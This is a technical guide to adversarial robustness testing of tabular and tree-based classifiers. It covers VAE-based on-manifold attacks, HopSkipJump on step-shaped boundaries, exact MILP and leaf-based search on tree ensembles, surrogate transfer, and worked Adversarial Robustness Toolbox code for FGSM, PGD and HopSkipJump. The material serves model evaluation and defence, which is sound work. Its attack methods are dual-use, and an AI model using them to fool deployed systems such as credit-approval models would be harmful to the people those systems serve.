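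An attacker may be able to fool the foundation model TabICL without access to it. On the LCLD dataset, adversarial rows made for VIME, an ordinary network, reduced TabICL's accuracy to 8.8%, slightly below the 10.2% from attacking TabICL directly. The direct attack must therefore have missed some valid adversarial examples.

Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that replaces rows in the context with adversarial ones without changing the model's parameters. On LCLD, this raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. An adversarially trained STG reached 81.5%, which is higher than the ordinary STG's clean accuracy of 66.0%. Since the test again covers only one class, part of that gain may come from predicting that class more often.

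### Attacks that stay close to real data

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens et al., 2025) argues that norms are the wrong way to limit an attack's changes to tabular data. Switching a category always adds a large fixed distance, while a number can change by any small amount, so a norm limit discourages changes to categories. Norms also don't account for correlations between features, so attacks often produce rows unlike any in the data.

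Their attack uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each row into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and reconstructs the row from it. The attack encodes the original row and adds a change δ to its latent code. It then decodes the result and passes it to the classifier. Gradient descent adjusts δ to minimise

λ · max(margin, 0) + ‖δ‖₂²,

where the margin is positive while the classifier is still right and λ sets how much misclassification matters compared with the size of the change. The decoder has learned to produce realistic rows, and it chooses one category for each categorical feature, so a fractional job cannot occur.

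The comparison used six datasets and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 for PGD. The table gives some results for an MLP. The last two columns show the share of rows that were misclassified and were not outliers.

| Dataset | PGD, success | VAE attack, success | PGD, success without outliers | VAE attack, success without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% | 51.0% | 20.8% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | 96.8% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% |
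| Electricity | 62.6% | 80.2% | 62.6% | 77.8% |
| German credit | 89.5% | 9.4% | 70.4% | 9.4% |

The VAE attack almost always failed on the German credit data, which has only 1,000 rows. The VAE correctly reconstructed just 74% of the category values in that dataset, so the low success rate may reflect a poor VAE rather than a robust classifier.

The outlier test favours the VAE attack because it measures distance in the latent space of the same VAE. Its printed formula is also probably wrong, because it compares the distance with a threshold meant for the squared distance. For 16 latent dimensions, this sets the limit at 26.3 instead of 5.1. If the code does the same, the test misses many outliers from every attack. PGD ran at only one budget, a large one, so the results do not show how many outliers it would produce with smaller changes.

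A more basic problem is that the latent code does not limit how far the row moves. He and colleagues train the VAE to separate the classes, so a change in the latent code may turn a typical low earner into a typical high earner, and the classifier may then be right to predict a high income. A plausible row may also be invalid, because nothing forces the decoder to satisfy an exact rule such as the instalment formula.

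### When a norm-bounded test is still useful

Invalid rows do reach models, for example when a sensor drifts, a program fills a missing category with an average, or a service accepts raw numbers without checking them. If the network in the example receives (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) through such a fault, its prediction matters even though the job does not exist. A norm-bounded attack then estimates the worst case for small errors in every column, but it does not cover a misplaced decimal point, which changes one column by far more than ε.

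Norm-bounded tests are also useful for proofs. A formal certificate for the whole ε-ball covers every valid row inside it. It does not cover a change from one job to another, because that moves the row outside the ball.

If a system rejects invalid rows, only valid adversarial examples count. A robustness report can follow Simonetto and colleagues (2021) in giving two success rates, one for all misclassified rows and one for those that also satisfy the constraints.

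## Testing decision trees and other models without gradients

A decision tree compares one column at a time with a fixed threshold, and every row that takes the same path gets the same output. The gradient is therefore zero between thresholds, so FGSM and PGD can't use it to decide how to change the input. HopSkipJump still runs because it needs only predicted labels, but attacks that use the model's thresholds usually find adversarial examples closer to the original input in less time.

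### A tree with one split

Suppose a bank's decision tree has a single split, at an income of 50,000. It gives approval a score of 0.2 below that threshold and 0.9 at or above it. For an applicant whose correct label is approval, the cross-entropy loss is about 1.61 below the threshold and 0.11 at or above it. The gradient of the loss is zero everywhere except at 50,000, where the loss jumps and the gradient is undefined.

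If the software supplies a gradient of zero, FGSM gives x′ = x + ε · sign(0) = x. Suppose an applicant earns 50,400, which is 0.252 on a scale where 200,000 is 1, and a reduction of just over 0.002 would change the label. FGSM with ε = 0.1 could move the income about 50 times as far, but it returns the row unchanged. If a tester counts such rows as having survived the attack, the reported robust accuracy will equal the clean accuracy at every ε. Testers should therefore check that an attack changed the rows before interpreting its result.

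PGD with a random start can hide the problem. The start moves the applicant's income by up to 0.1 in either direction, which crosses the threshold about 49% of the time. The later steps change nothing, so PGD is just random sampling, and its success rate is a poor measure of how close the threshold is.

Tree ensembles have the same difficulty. A random forest averages the outputs of trees trained on different samples of the data, and gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of trees trained in sequence to correct earlier errors. The combined output has more and smaller steps than a single tree's output but is still flat between them.

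### Support vector machines and logistic regression have gradients

Unlike decision trees, logistic regression and linear support vector machines (SVMs) have gradients that an attack can use, though people often group all three as "classical" models. Logistic regression has a smooth loss, and FGSM is the best possible ℓ∞ attack on its two-class form. A linear SVM computes a score w · x + b, whose gradient is w.

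FGSM and PGD need a score that varies smoothly with the input, and SVMs with the usual kernels have one. An SVM's label jumps at the decision boundary, as a neural network's does. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) lists SVMs as non-differentiable alongside decision trees, but its own attack on a linear SVM moves the input at right angles to the boundary, which is the direction of the gradient. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) uses projected gradient descent to attack an SVM with a curved boundary.

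Like a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier has no useful gradient. It takes a vote among the closest training rows, and that vote stays the same until a different row becomes one of the neighbours.

### HopSkipJump at a step-shaped boundary

The decision boundary of a tree ensemble consists of flat faces that meet at right angles, and each face lies at a threshold of one column. HopSkipJump's binary search can find such a face from labels as easily as a smooth boundary. Although the model has no gradient, the direction estimate still points, on average, in the direction that most quickly increases the share of wrong labels in a small ball around the current point. On a single face, moving in this direction changes only one column.

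The theorems behind HopSkipJump do not apply to tree ensembles. The theorems assume a margin that changes smoothly and has a nonzero gradient at the boundary, but a tree ensemble's margin is flat on both sides of the boundary. Chen and colleagues note that "gradient direction" needs another definition for such a model.

The number of columns also affects the attack's settings. For a table with d = 14 columns and the ℓ2 norm, the formulas give

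search tolerance = 14^(−1.5) ≈ 0.019, probe length = (current distance)/14.

The tolerance is a fraction of the length of the line between the original row and the wrong-label row. The binary search stops after six queries, compared with 18 on CIFAR-10, and its result can be as much as 1.9% of the line's length past the threshold. If the two rows differ only in income, by 0.5 on the scale above, the error can reach about 0.0095, or 1,900 in income. Ten more queries at the end would reduce the income error to less than 2.

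With so few columns, HopSkipJump estimates the direction much more accurately than it does on images. For 100 probes on a flat boundary, the formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gives an expected cosine of 0.91 between the estimated and true directions, compared with 0.14 on CIFAR-10. However, the attack can still end at a poor local optimum even when the direction is accurate.

Suppose all 14 columns of a row are 0, and the ensemble gives a wrong label when column 1 exceeds 0.5 or column 2 exceeds 0.2. If HopSkipJump has reached the threshold in column 1 with the other columns back at 0, its probes have length 0.5/14, or about 0.036, which is too short to reach the closer threshold in column 2. The attack steps further out along column 1, searches back to the same place and reports a distance of 0.5 instead of 0.2. Restarts would help here, because a line from the row towards uniform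 random noise crosses the threshold in column 2 first in 80% of cases. But a real ensemble can have thousands of separate regions, and a few restarts may miss the closest.

Probes can also all return the same label. If the wrong label requires k columns to be past their thresholds at once, only about one in 2ᵏ probes around the corner where those thresholds meet returns it. For k = 7, there is a 46% chance that all 100 probes in the first iteration return the original label, which leaves the attack without a direction. That corner is already the point in its region closest to the original input, so the attack can't find a closer one there, but the probes give no information about other regions.

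### The random-forest experiment

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a random forest for MNIST digits. The model set each pixel to 0 or 1 by comparing its brightness with a threshold, then passed the result to the forest. The attack changed the original greyscale image, so the test covered both the thresholding and the forest.

| Pixel threshold | Clean accuracy | HopSkipJump, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
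| 0.1 | 96% | About 96% of adversarial examples within a distance of 3 after 1,000 queries |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | Median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries; 99% within 3 after 25,000 |

The result at a threshold of 0.1 is less impressive than it looks. Raising a black pixel just past the threshold changes it by about 0.1, so raising all 784 pixels moves the image a distance of at most 0.1 × √784, or 2.8. A distance of 3 is therefore enough to make any digit completely white after rounding. The forest gives that white image a single label, so this change alone would fool it on about nine digits in ten, without any search.

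The second result is better evidence that the attack works without a smooth boundary. With a threshold of 0.5, an attack limited to a distance of 3 can flip only about 36 fully black pixels. HopSkipJump needed many more queries to succeed, while Boundary Attack still had a median distance of 5 after 25,000 queries. But the experiment is a fairly simple case because every pixel in this model has the same threshold, while a forest trained directly on a table can have many different thresholds in each column.

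The experiment used only the ℓ2 norm. Over 91% of MNIST pixels are below 0.1 or above 0.9, so each must change by at least 0.4 to cross the rounding threshold of 0.5. An ℓ∞ test at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 would leave nearly all of the rounded image unchanged.

### Reading the path through one tree

A tester who has the model can read its thresholds directly. Papernot and colleagues introduced an attack that does this for a single tree. It starts at the leaf that the row reaches and goes up one split at a time, searching the other branch at each split, until it finds a leaf with a different label. It then changes only the columns that conflict with the path to that leaf.

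For example, suppose a tree handles applicants in two groups:

- Income below 50,000: reject if savings are below 10,000, otherwise approve.
- Income of 50,000 or more: reject if debt exceeds 30,000, otherwise approve.

The tree approves an applicant with an income of 51,000, savings of 4,000 and a debt of 20,000. The attack goes up to the debt split, finds the neighbouring rejection leaf and raises the debt to just over 30,000. This is a valid adversarial example, but the first leaf the attack finds is not always the closest. Here, reducing the income by just over 1,000 would also have led to rejection.

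*ART decision tree classifier attack*, a notebook for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, demonstrates the method on small images of digits, where it often changes only one or two features. The method moves each changed feature past a threshold by a set offset, which is 0.001 by default. A very large offset can push a feature outside its normal range.

For one tree, the closest adversarial example is also easy to compute. Each leaf covers a box defined by the thresholds on its path. To find the closest point in a box, a tester moves each column's value to the nearest one the box permits. The tester can then measure the distance to every leaf with a different label and take the smallest.

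### Exact search in an ensemble

An ensemble is much harder to test, because changing one column can move the row to a new leaf in many trees at once, and some of those moves may favour the original label. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input gives a tree ensemble a positive total is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of this problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

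The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into trees. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes a column, with values above 0.5 meaning true, and each clause becomes a tree. A tree outputs 1 if its clause holds and −m if it fails, where m is the number of clauses. With 13 clauses, the total is 13 if all hold and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any fails. Finding an input with a positive total therefore solves the puzzle.

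This worst case does not make every trained ensemble hard to attack. Kantchelian and colleagues find the exact minimum distance by mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear formula when some variables must be whole numbers. MILP suits trees because their predictions depend only on which side of each threshold a value lies, which leaves finitely many cases.

The program has a variable p for every threshold, equal to 1 if the column is below it and 0 otherwise, and a variable for every leaf. Constraints keep the thresholds in each column consistent, select exactly one leaf per tree and require the selected leaves to add up to the wrong label. The distance is linear in the p variables. Suppose a row has an income of 0.3 and the ensemble's only income thresholds are 0.25 and 0.4, with variables p₁ and p₂. The contribution of income to the squared ℓ2 distance is

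0.05² · p₁ + 0.1² · (1 − p₂).

This is 0.0025 if income falls below 0.25, 0.01 if it rises to 0.4 or more, and zero in between.

The program can also enforce some feature constraints exactly. For a one-hot code with three jobs, requiring exactly two of the three columns to be below 0.5 allows a change from one job to another and rules out fractional codes.

If the solver finishes, it gives an adversarial example and, unlike an ordinary attack, proves that no closer one exists, apart from a small numerical tolerance. This also certifies that the row is robust at every smaller perturbation budget.

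Kantchelian and colleagues used the method on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. They compared 100 images under four distance measures, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Boosted trees and a random forest had error rates of 0.25% or less but were the easiest models to fool under every measure. Part of the gap between them and the neural network might arise because the network was tested with projected gradient descent, which gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that fools a model. But a model built from many linear classifiers, which the solver could attack exactly, was about as robust as the neural network, so the trees do seem to be less robust.

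They then trained a boosted model on more than 11 million adversarial examples, each with at most 28 altered pixels. It was the most robust of their models when distance was measured by the number of pixels changed, but it was less robust than the original boosted trees under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The solver had not finished on this model after a day. When exact search takes too long, the tester can stop it and use the best example found so far, whose distance from the original input is again only an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance.

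### Moving from leaf to leaf

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents an attack that is faster than exact methods but isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change that alters the prediction. It describes a row by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves the row reaches, one per tree. All rows with the same tuple lie in one box in feature space and get the same prediction.

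1. Start from a row with a wrong label and find its leaf tuple.
2. List the valid tuples that differ from it in one tree and could bring the row closer to the original.
3. Discard those with the original label.
4. For each of the rest, compute the distance from the original row to the closest point in the box.
5. Move to the tuple with the smallest distance, and repeat until none is closer.

Moving from one leaf to another can cross a large flat region where small probes would all return the same label, and it can change several columns at once. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with three small trees and two columns. In their example, the path along the boundary from one corner to another that is closer to the original input first leads away from that input. An attack that accepts only improvements therefore stops at the first corner, while the leaf-based attack jumps to the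 closer one.

Each iteration of Zhang and colleagues' attack takes about as much work as one prediction by the whole ensemble, while HopSkipJump uses at least 100 queries. Their attack can still stop at a local optimum, so they run it from 20 random starts.

They compared it with exact search and four other attacks on gradient-boosted trees, with every column scaled to the range 0 to 1. SignOPT is a later version of Opt Attack and, like HopSkipJump, needs only labels. Cube is a random search that uses scores. RBA-Appr searches over training rows from the opposite class. The table below omits RBA-Appr and gives the average ℓ∞ distance and the time per row.

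| Dataset | HopSkipJump | SignOPT | Cube | Leaf-based | Exact (MILP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.256 (0.07 s) | 0.258 (0.31 s) | 0.530 (0.23 s) | 0.235 (0.001 s) | 0.222 (0.01 s) |
| Diabetes | 0.078 (0.07 s) | 0.083 (0.34 s) | 0.080 (0.24 s) | 0.059 (0.002 s) | 0.056 (0.08 s) |
| Forest cover | 0.074 (0.21 s) | 0.047 (0.51 s) | 0.036 (0.96 s) | 0.032 (0.04 s) | 0.028 (10 min) |
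| HIGGS (physics) | 0.012 (0.16 s) | 0.009 (0.47 s) | 0.005 (0.86 s) | 0.004 (0.04 s) | 0.004 (52 min) |
| Web spam | 0.023 (0.45 s) | 0.013 (1.01 s) | 0.003 (0.87 s) | 0.001 (0.05 s) | 0.0008 (27.5 s) |
| MNIST | 0.117 (28.7 s) | 0.195 (3.70 s) | 0.056 (4.42 s) | 0.029 (0.24 s) | 0.014 (375 s) |

HopSkipJump's average distance was 15% above the exact minimum on the breast cancer data but almost 30 times the minimum on web spam. A tester who used it alone at a budget of 0.01 could conclude that the web spam model was fairly robust, even though the average row has an adversarial example less than a tenth of that distance away. The leaf-based attack stayed within about twice the exact minimum on all six datasets.

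Exact search was faster than HopSkipJump on the breast cancer model and about as fast on the diabetes model, so there is little reason to use anything else for ensembles this easy to solve.

The comparison is not entirely even, because HopSkipJump and SignOPT began from one starting point while Cube and the leaf-based attack used 20. Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of starts from 1 to 40, and report that the leaf-based attack needed only a few to find close adversarial examples. The HopSkipJump time of 28.7 seconds for MNIST is unreliable, since they mark it as fluctuating and give 1.8 seconds elsewhere in the paper.

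HopSkipJump can also distort comparisons between models. On MNIST, robust training increased the exact average distance about 19-fold, from 0.014 to 0.270, but the distance HopSkipJump found rose only 3.3-fold, from 0.117 to 0.389. On web spam, the exact distance again rose about 19-fold, but HopSkipJump's estimate rose less than twofold. HopSkipJump understated the relative improvement because it greatly overestimated the robustness of the ordinary models.

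On random forests, the leaf-based attack's average ℓ2 distance matched the minimum possible, to the reported precision, on six of nine datasets and exceeded it by at most 7% on the other three.

### Searching with scores

When a tester can see an ensemble's scores but not its trees, the scores give a random search more information than labels alone. If a change to the input leads to a different leaf in one of 200 trees, the total score may shift slightly while the label stays the same. If the score shifts toward another label, the attack can keep the change and continue searching from there.

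Cube changes a few columns at a time to the edge of the ℓ∞ budget and keeps the change if the margin falls. It came closer than HopSkipJump on four of the six datasets in the table but did much worse on breast cancer, so both are worth running. MOEVA, the genetic algorithm for tables with feature constraints, also needs only the model's scores, so it can attack tree ensembles while searching for rows that satisfy those constraints.

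Estimating a gradient from scores works less well. If the attack raises income by 1 without crossing a threshold, the score does not change and the estimated slope is zero. Longer steps can cross thresholds, but then the estimate depends heavily on step length.

### Transfer from a neural surrogate

A tester can still use FGSM and PGD on trees indirectly. The tester trains a neural network to imitate the tree model, attacks the network with them, and submits the resulting rows to the tree model.

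Papernot and colleagues trained such surrogates using only labels from the target. They started with 100 MNIST images, queried the target for their labels and trained a first network. In each round that followed, they added a copy of every image, shifted slightly in the direction to which the network was most sensitive, then queried the target for the new labels and retrained. This doubles the number of images each round, so ten rounds take 102,400 queries. Copying only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third reduces this to 3,600.

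The surrogates copied a decision tree poorly. After nine rounds, neural networks matched the tree's predictions on about 49% to 63% of test images, depending on the version of the method, and matched the other four kinds of target on 77% to 89%. Logistic regression surrogates matched the tree on at most 42%.

In a separate experiment, however, the decision tree was the model most easily fooled by examples made for other models. It misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of them, depending on the source model, while a neural network misclassified at most 38.27%. The source models were trained on the original training data rather than on labels from the target model. Most of the changes were also large, with ε = 0.25 for FGSM, and a single tree is a fragile digit classifier. Testing the tree on random changes of the same size would show how much of the error comes from transfer.

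In their best-known result, Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate with 800 queries and used it to produce examples that fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time. This does not show that the attack works on trees either, because they found that Amazon's service used logistic regression.

According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), transfer tends to improve as the surrogate matches the target's boundary more closely. A tester should therefore report how often the surrogate and the trees agree. If they agree on only half the rows, a failed transfer attack provides almost no information about the trees' robustness. An example that fools the trees is still valid, and HopSkipJump or the leaf-based attack can start from it and may bring it closer to the original input.

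### A label-only attack for mixed columns

HopSkipJump's probes change every column by a small amount, which does not suit categorical columns. The preprint *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a label-only attack that treats numerical and categorical columns differently. The attack chooses which columns to change using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature.

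The attack picks one column at a time and favours those with large SHAP values. It moves a number by a random amount and clips it to the valid range, or replaces a category with another valid one. The changes grow until the label is wrong. The attack then finds the boundary with a binary search between the last row with the original label and the first with a wrong one. Finally, it moves columns back towards their original values and keeps each move that leaves the label wrong.

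Using whole categories avoids fractional codes, but SHAP values are an imperfect guide to the smallest change that would alter the prediction. In the tree with one split, applicants who earn 50,400 and 190,000 have the same SHAP value for income, even though their incomes are 400 and 140,000 from the threshold. Computing SHAP values also uses information from the model, so a fair query count has to include that information.

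Kazoom and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets with at most ten iterations per row. Against XGBoost, CatBoost, random forests and single decision trees, it succeeded on 95.73% to 97.61% of rows for credit approval and forest cover, and on 100% for the other three datasets. For credit approval, they compare their 95.73% on a decision tree with 32.37% from an earlier black-box attack. The 32.37% comes from another paper, which used a different tree with a clean accuracy of 84.97%, compared with 76.94% for theirs.

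Kazoom and colleagues discuss HopSkipJump but did not run it, so we can't conclude from these numbers that the attack is better. They report iterations instead of queries, and they give no distances alongside the success rates, so a success may involve a large change to the row.

On two of the datasets with 100% success, a small change to the input can change the correct answer. In Balance-Scale, the model predicts which way a scale tips from the weight on each side and its distance from the centre. With a weight of 3 at distance 2 on the left and a weight of 5 at distance 1 on the right, the scale tips left, because 3 × 2 is more than 5 × 1. Moving the left weight to distance 1 makes it tip right, so a model that changes its prediction is correct. Similarly, changing one square in Tic-tac-toe can change who has won.

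## Running the three attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source Python library for attacking and defending machine learning models. It includes FGSM, PGD and HopSkipJump and works with both neural networks and tree ensembles, so a tester can run all three attacks with similar code. However, the attacks have different default settings, some of which do not suit the usual image budgets.

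IBM started ART and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI organisation. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* says IBM's team leads its development. PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.18* credits DARPA, the US military's research agency, with funding. According to IBM Research, version 1.0 extended the library beyond deep learning to conventional models, and beyond images to other data, including tables.

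### From a trained model to a result

A test in ART has four stages.

1. Wrap the trained model in an estimator, which gives models from different frameworks the same interface.
2. Create an attack object from the estimator and the attack's settings.
3. Pass an array of inputs to the attack's generate() method, which returns one output for each input.
4. Classify the outputs with the same estimator and measure how far each is from its original.

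In the last stage, the tester has to check which outputs are adversarial examples, because generate() does not mark them. A failed PGD run usually returns a changed input that does not fool the model.

The estimator also stores settings that affect the attack, including the valid feature range (clip_values), any preprocessing and, for a PyTorch model, the loss. ART's PGD has no argument for choosing a loss, so a tester who wants to run PGD with both cross-entropy and a margin loss has to wrap the same model twice.

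### Which attacks an estimator can run

According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* page, FastGradientMethod (ART's class for FGSM) and ProjectedGradientDescent need a classifier that supplies loss gradients. HopSkipJump accepts any classifier.

| Estimator | What it supplies | FGSM and PGD | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and Keras networks | Predictions and loss gradients | Yes | Yes |
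| Scikit-learn logistic regression and SVMs | Predictions and loss gradients | Yes | Yes |
| Scikit-learn trees, forests and boosted trees | Predictions | No | Yes |
| XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost | Predictions | No | Yes |
| BlackBoxClassifier | Predictions from any function | No | Yes |

If the estimator does not supply gradients, ART raises an error when the tester creates the FGSM or PGD object. Without this check, FGSM on a tree would silently return every row unchanged, because the tree's gradient is zero.

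ART also has a wrapper that estimates gradients by querying a model for its scores. FGSM and PGD will run without an error on a tree ensemble inside this wrapper, but they may not be suitable for it, because the ensemble's scores are flat between thresholds and this makes the gradient estimates unreliable.

BlackBoxClassifier needs only a function that takes inputs and returns predictions, so it can connect ART to a remote service. The toolbox's example notebook *ART BlackBox Classifier* runs HopSkipJump against a model hosted on IBM Watson, using only the model's predictions. The function can also count the inputs it receives, which is useful because generate() returns the adversarial examples but not the number of queries.

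A tester can wrap a whole scikit-learn pipeline as one model, so the attack includes its scaling and other preprocessing. ART then treats the pipeline as a classifier that supplies only predictions, so HopSkipJump can attack it but FGSM and PGD cannot, even if the last stage is an SVM with usable gradients.

### Arguments and defaults

The table gives the main arguments and their default values. A dash means that the attack does not have the argument.

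| Argument | Meaning | FGSM | PGD | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| norm | Norm used by the attack | ∞ | ∞ | 2 |
| eps | Perturbation budget | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| eps_step | Step size | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| max_iter | Number of steps or iterations | – | 100 | 50 |
| num_random_init | Number of random starts | 0 | 0 | – |
| max_eval | Most probes in one direction estimate | – | – | 10,000 |
| init_eval | Probes in the first direction estimate | – | – | 100 |
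| init_size | Most attempts to find a starting point | – | – | 100 |

For FGSM, eps_step matters only when the tester sets minimal=True. ART then looks for the smallest budget at which FGSM succeeds, raising the budget in steps of eps_step up to eps. With the defaults it can try only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so a test on CIFAR-10 would need a much smaller step, such as 1/255.

### FGSM and PGD on a PyTorch image model

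The code below tests a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network normalises its own input, so the attack works on pixel values from 0 to 1.

```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from art.attacks.evasion import FastGradientMethod, ProjectedGradientDescent
from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier

# model: a trained network that returns logits
# x: float32 images, shape (N, 3, 32, 32), values from 0 to 1
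# y: N integer labels
classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model,
    loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32),
    nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0),
)

eps = 8 / 255
attacks = {
    "FGSM": FastGradientMethod(classifier, norm=np.inf, eps=eps),
    "PGD": ProjectedGradientDescent(
        classifier, norm=np.inf, eps=eps, eps_step=2 / 255,
        max_iter=40, num_random_init=5,
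    ),
}

clean = classifier.predict(x).argmax(axis=1) == y
print("Clean accuracy:", clean.mean())

for name, attack in attacks.items():
    x_adv = attack.generate(x=x, y=y)
    change = (x_adv - x).reshape(len(x), -1)
    linf = np.abs(change).max(axis=1)
    l2 = np.linalg.norm(change, axis=1)

    assert np.isfinite(x_adv).all()
    assert linf.max() <= eps + 1e-6
    assert x_adv.min() >= -1e-6 and x_adv.max() <= 1 + 1e-6

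    robust = clean & (classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) == y)
    print(name, "robust accuracy:", robust.mean())
    print("Median and largest linf:", np.median(linf), linf.max())
    print("Median l2:", np.median(l2))
```

The three assertions stop the test if any output contains an invalid number, exceeds the budget or leaves the valid range. The tolerance of 0.000001 allows for rounding errors.

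The distances help detect other mistakes. FGSM should change at least one pixel value in nearly every image by the full 8/255, so its median ℓ∞ distance should be about 0.0314. A median of zero means the attack is not changing the images, perhaps because the gradients are zero. The ℓ2 distance should not exceed about 1.74, its value when every feature changes by 8/255.

PGD's 40 steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by 80/255 in total, five times the width of the permitted range. With five random starts, the attack computes up to 200 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM. These settings are a reasonable first test, but the tester still has to check whether more steps, other step sizes or other losses lower the accuracy much further.

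### Leaving PGD's step size and start at their defaults

If a tester reduces eps to 8/255 but leaves eps_step at 0.1, each step is more than three times eps, so PGD can only jump between corners of the ε-ball.

By default, PGD also starts at the original input, so its first step gives the same image as FGSM. Any of the other 99 steps can undo a successful attack, and the version of ART that Doldo and colleagues examined did not check for success during a run. With these settings, PGD can be weaker than FGSM despite computing 100 times as many gradients.

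Setting eps_step to a quarter of eps avoids oversized steps. To make up for the missing check, a tester can repeat the attack with different values of max_iter and count it as successful on an image if any run succeeds.

ART's PGD uses num_random_init=0 by default, which makes it the basic iterative method. A value of 1 gives one random start, and larger values give restarts. "PGD with ART's default settings" therefore lacks the random start that Mądry and colleagues used.

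PGD also has a random_eps argument, which draws a budget at random instead of using the one the tester chose. The option comes from work on FGSM training, and according to the documentation, its effect with PGD is untested. It should stay off for measurements of robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

### Changing the norm

HopSkipJump uses the ℓ2 norm by default, while FGSM and PGD use ℓ∞. If a tester runs PGD and HopSkipJump without setting the norm, the results are not directly comparable. Setting `norm` to the same value in every attack avoids the problem.

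The size of the changes a budget allows also depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, PGD's default budget of 0.3 allows every pixel value to change by up to 0.3. If the tester switches to ℓ2 but keeps eps=0.3, a change spread evenly across the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image can move each by only about 0.0054, or 1.4/255.

### Input scale and clipping

The values in x, eps, eps_step and clip_values must all use the same scale. For images from 0 to 255, the example above would need eps=8, eps_step=2 and clip_values=(0, 255).

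If the images run from 0 to 255 but clip_values is (0, 1), clipping pulls nearly every pixel value down towards 1, whatever its gradient. Omitting clip_values can produce pixel values below 0 or above 1, which could not occur in a real image. The assertions in the code can detect these errors if they use the correct range.

The estimator can also include preprocessing. ART has classes for standardisation by mean and standard deviation and for defences such as JPEG compression. When a defence is not differentiable, ART usually computes gradients as if it were the identity function, which is the simplest form of BPDA.

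The library also includes transformations for EOT, such as random rotation and added noise, which help test randomised defences. The tester has to choose transformations that match the randomness in the defence.

### Labels and logits

When y is missing, FGSM and PGD use the model's predictions as labels to avoid label leaking. If the model already misclassifies an input, the attack pushes it away from the wrong label and may make the prediction correct.

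Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. The attack makes the model misclassify 60 of these 90 and accidentally corrects 4 of the other 10. Comparing the final predictions with the true labels gives an accuracy of 34%, which wrongly includes those 4 images. The code above counts only images classified correctly both before and after the attack, so it would report 30%.

For a targeted attack, y must contain the target labels. If a tester sets targeted=True but passes the true labels, FGSM and PGD will lower the loss for the correct class, and accuracy is likely to rise.

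The PyTorch model in the example must return logits, because PyTorch's CrossEntropyLoss applies softmax itself. If the model ends with a softmax layer, the loss applies softmax a second time. The predictions stay the same, but the gradient has to pass through the model's softmax and can nearly vanish there when the model is confident. The tester could then mistake a coding error for robustness.

### Masks and per-feature budgets

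FGSM, PGD and HopSkipJump all accept a mask in generate(). A zero in the mask prevents the attack from changing the corresponding feature, and a one allows changes. For tabular data, a mask with one entry per column can protect immutable features such as age in every row. A mask with the same shape as the data can protect different columns in different rows.

FGSM and PGD also accept an array of budgets in eps, which is useful when columns have different limits under ℓ∞. If income can change by 0.025 and debt by 0.1, the array holds these two values in the order of the columns. eps_step should be an array of the same shape, with a positive step for each column. For columns that must not change, a mask is better than a budget of zero.

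HopSkipJump has no eps argument, so it cannot use this array. Instead, the tester can divide each column by its budget and run the attack under ℓ∞ on the rescaled data, converting each query back to the original units before passing it to the model. A distance of 1 or less then means every column stayed within its budget.

### HopSkipJump on a random forest

The next example attacks a scikit-learn random forest on tabular data whose columns all lie between 0 and 1. Test values outside the training data's range would violate clip_values, so the tester must clip them first or choose a wider range.

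```python
import numpy as np
from art.attacks.evasion import HopSkipJump
from art.estimators.classification import SklearnClassifier

# forest: a fitted RandomForestClassifier
# x: float32 rows, all columns between 0 and 1
# y: integer labels starting at 0
classifier = SklearnClassifier(model=forest, clip_values=(0.0, 1.0))

def labels(rows):
    return classifier.predict(rows).argmax(axis=1)

clean = labels(x) == y
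x0, y0 = x[clean], y[clean]
attack = HopSkipJump(classifier, norm=2, max_iter=50)
x_adv = attack.generate(x=x0)

# Move each result back towards its original row
low = np.zeros((len(x0), 1))
high = np.ones((len(x0), 1))
for _ in range(20):
    mid = (low + high) / 2
    wrong = (labels(x0 + mid * (x_adv - x0)) != y0).reshape(-1, 1)
    low = np.where(wrong, low, mid)
    high = np.where(wrong, mid, high)
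x_adv = x0 + high * (x_adv - x0)

assert np.isfinite(x_adv).all()
assert x_adv.min() >= -1e-6 and x_adv.max() <= 1 + 1e-6

success = labels(x_adv) != y0
length = np.linalg.norm(x_adv - x0, axis=1)
distance = np.where(success, length, np.inf)
print("Clean accuracy:", clean.mean())
print("Median distance:", np.median(distance))

for eps in (0.1, 0.2, 0.5):
    broken = distance <= eps
    print(eps, "robust accuracy:", clean.mean() * (1 - broken.mean()))
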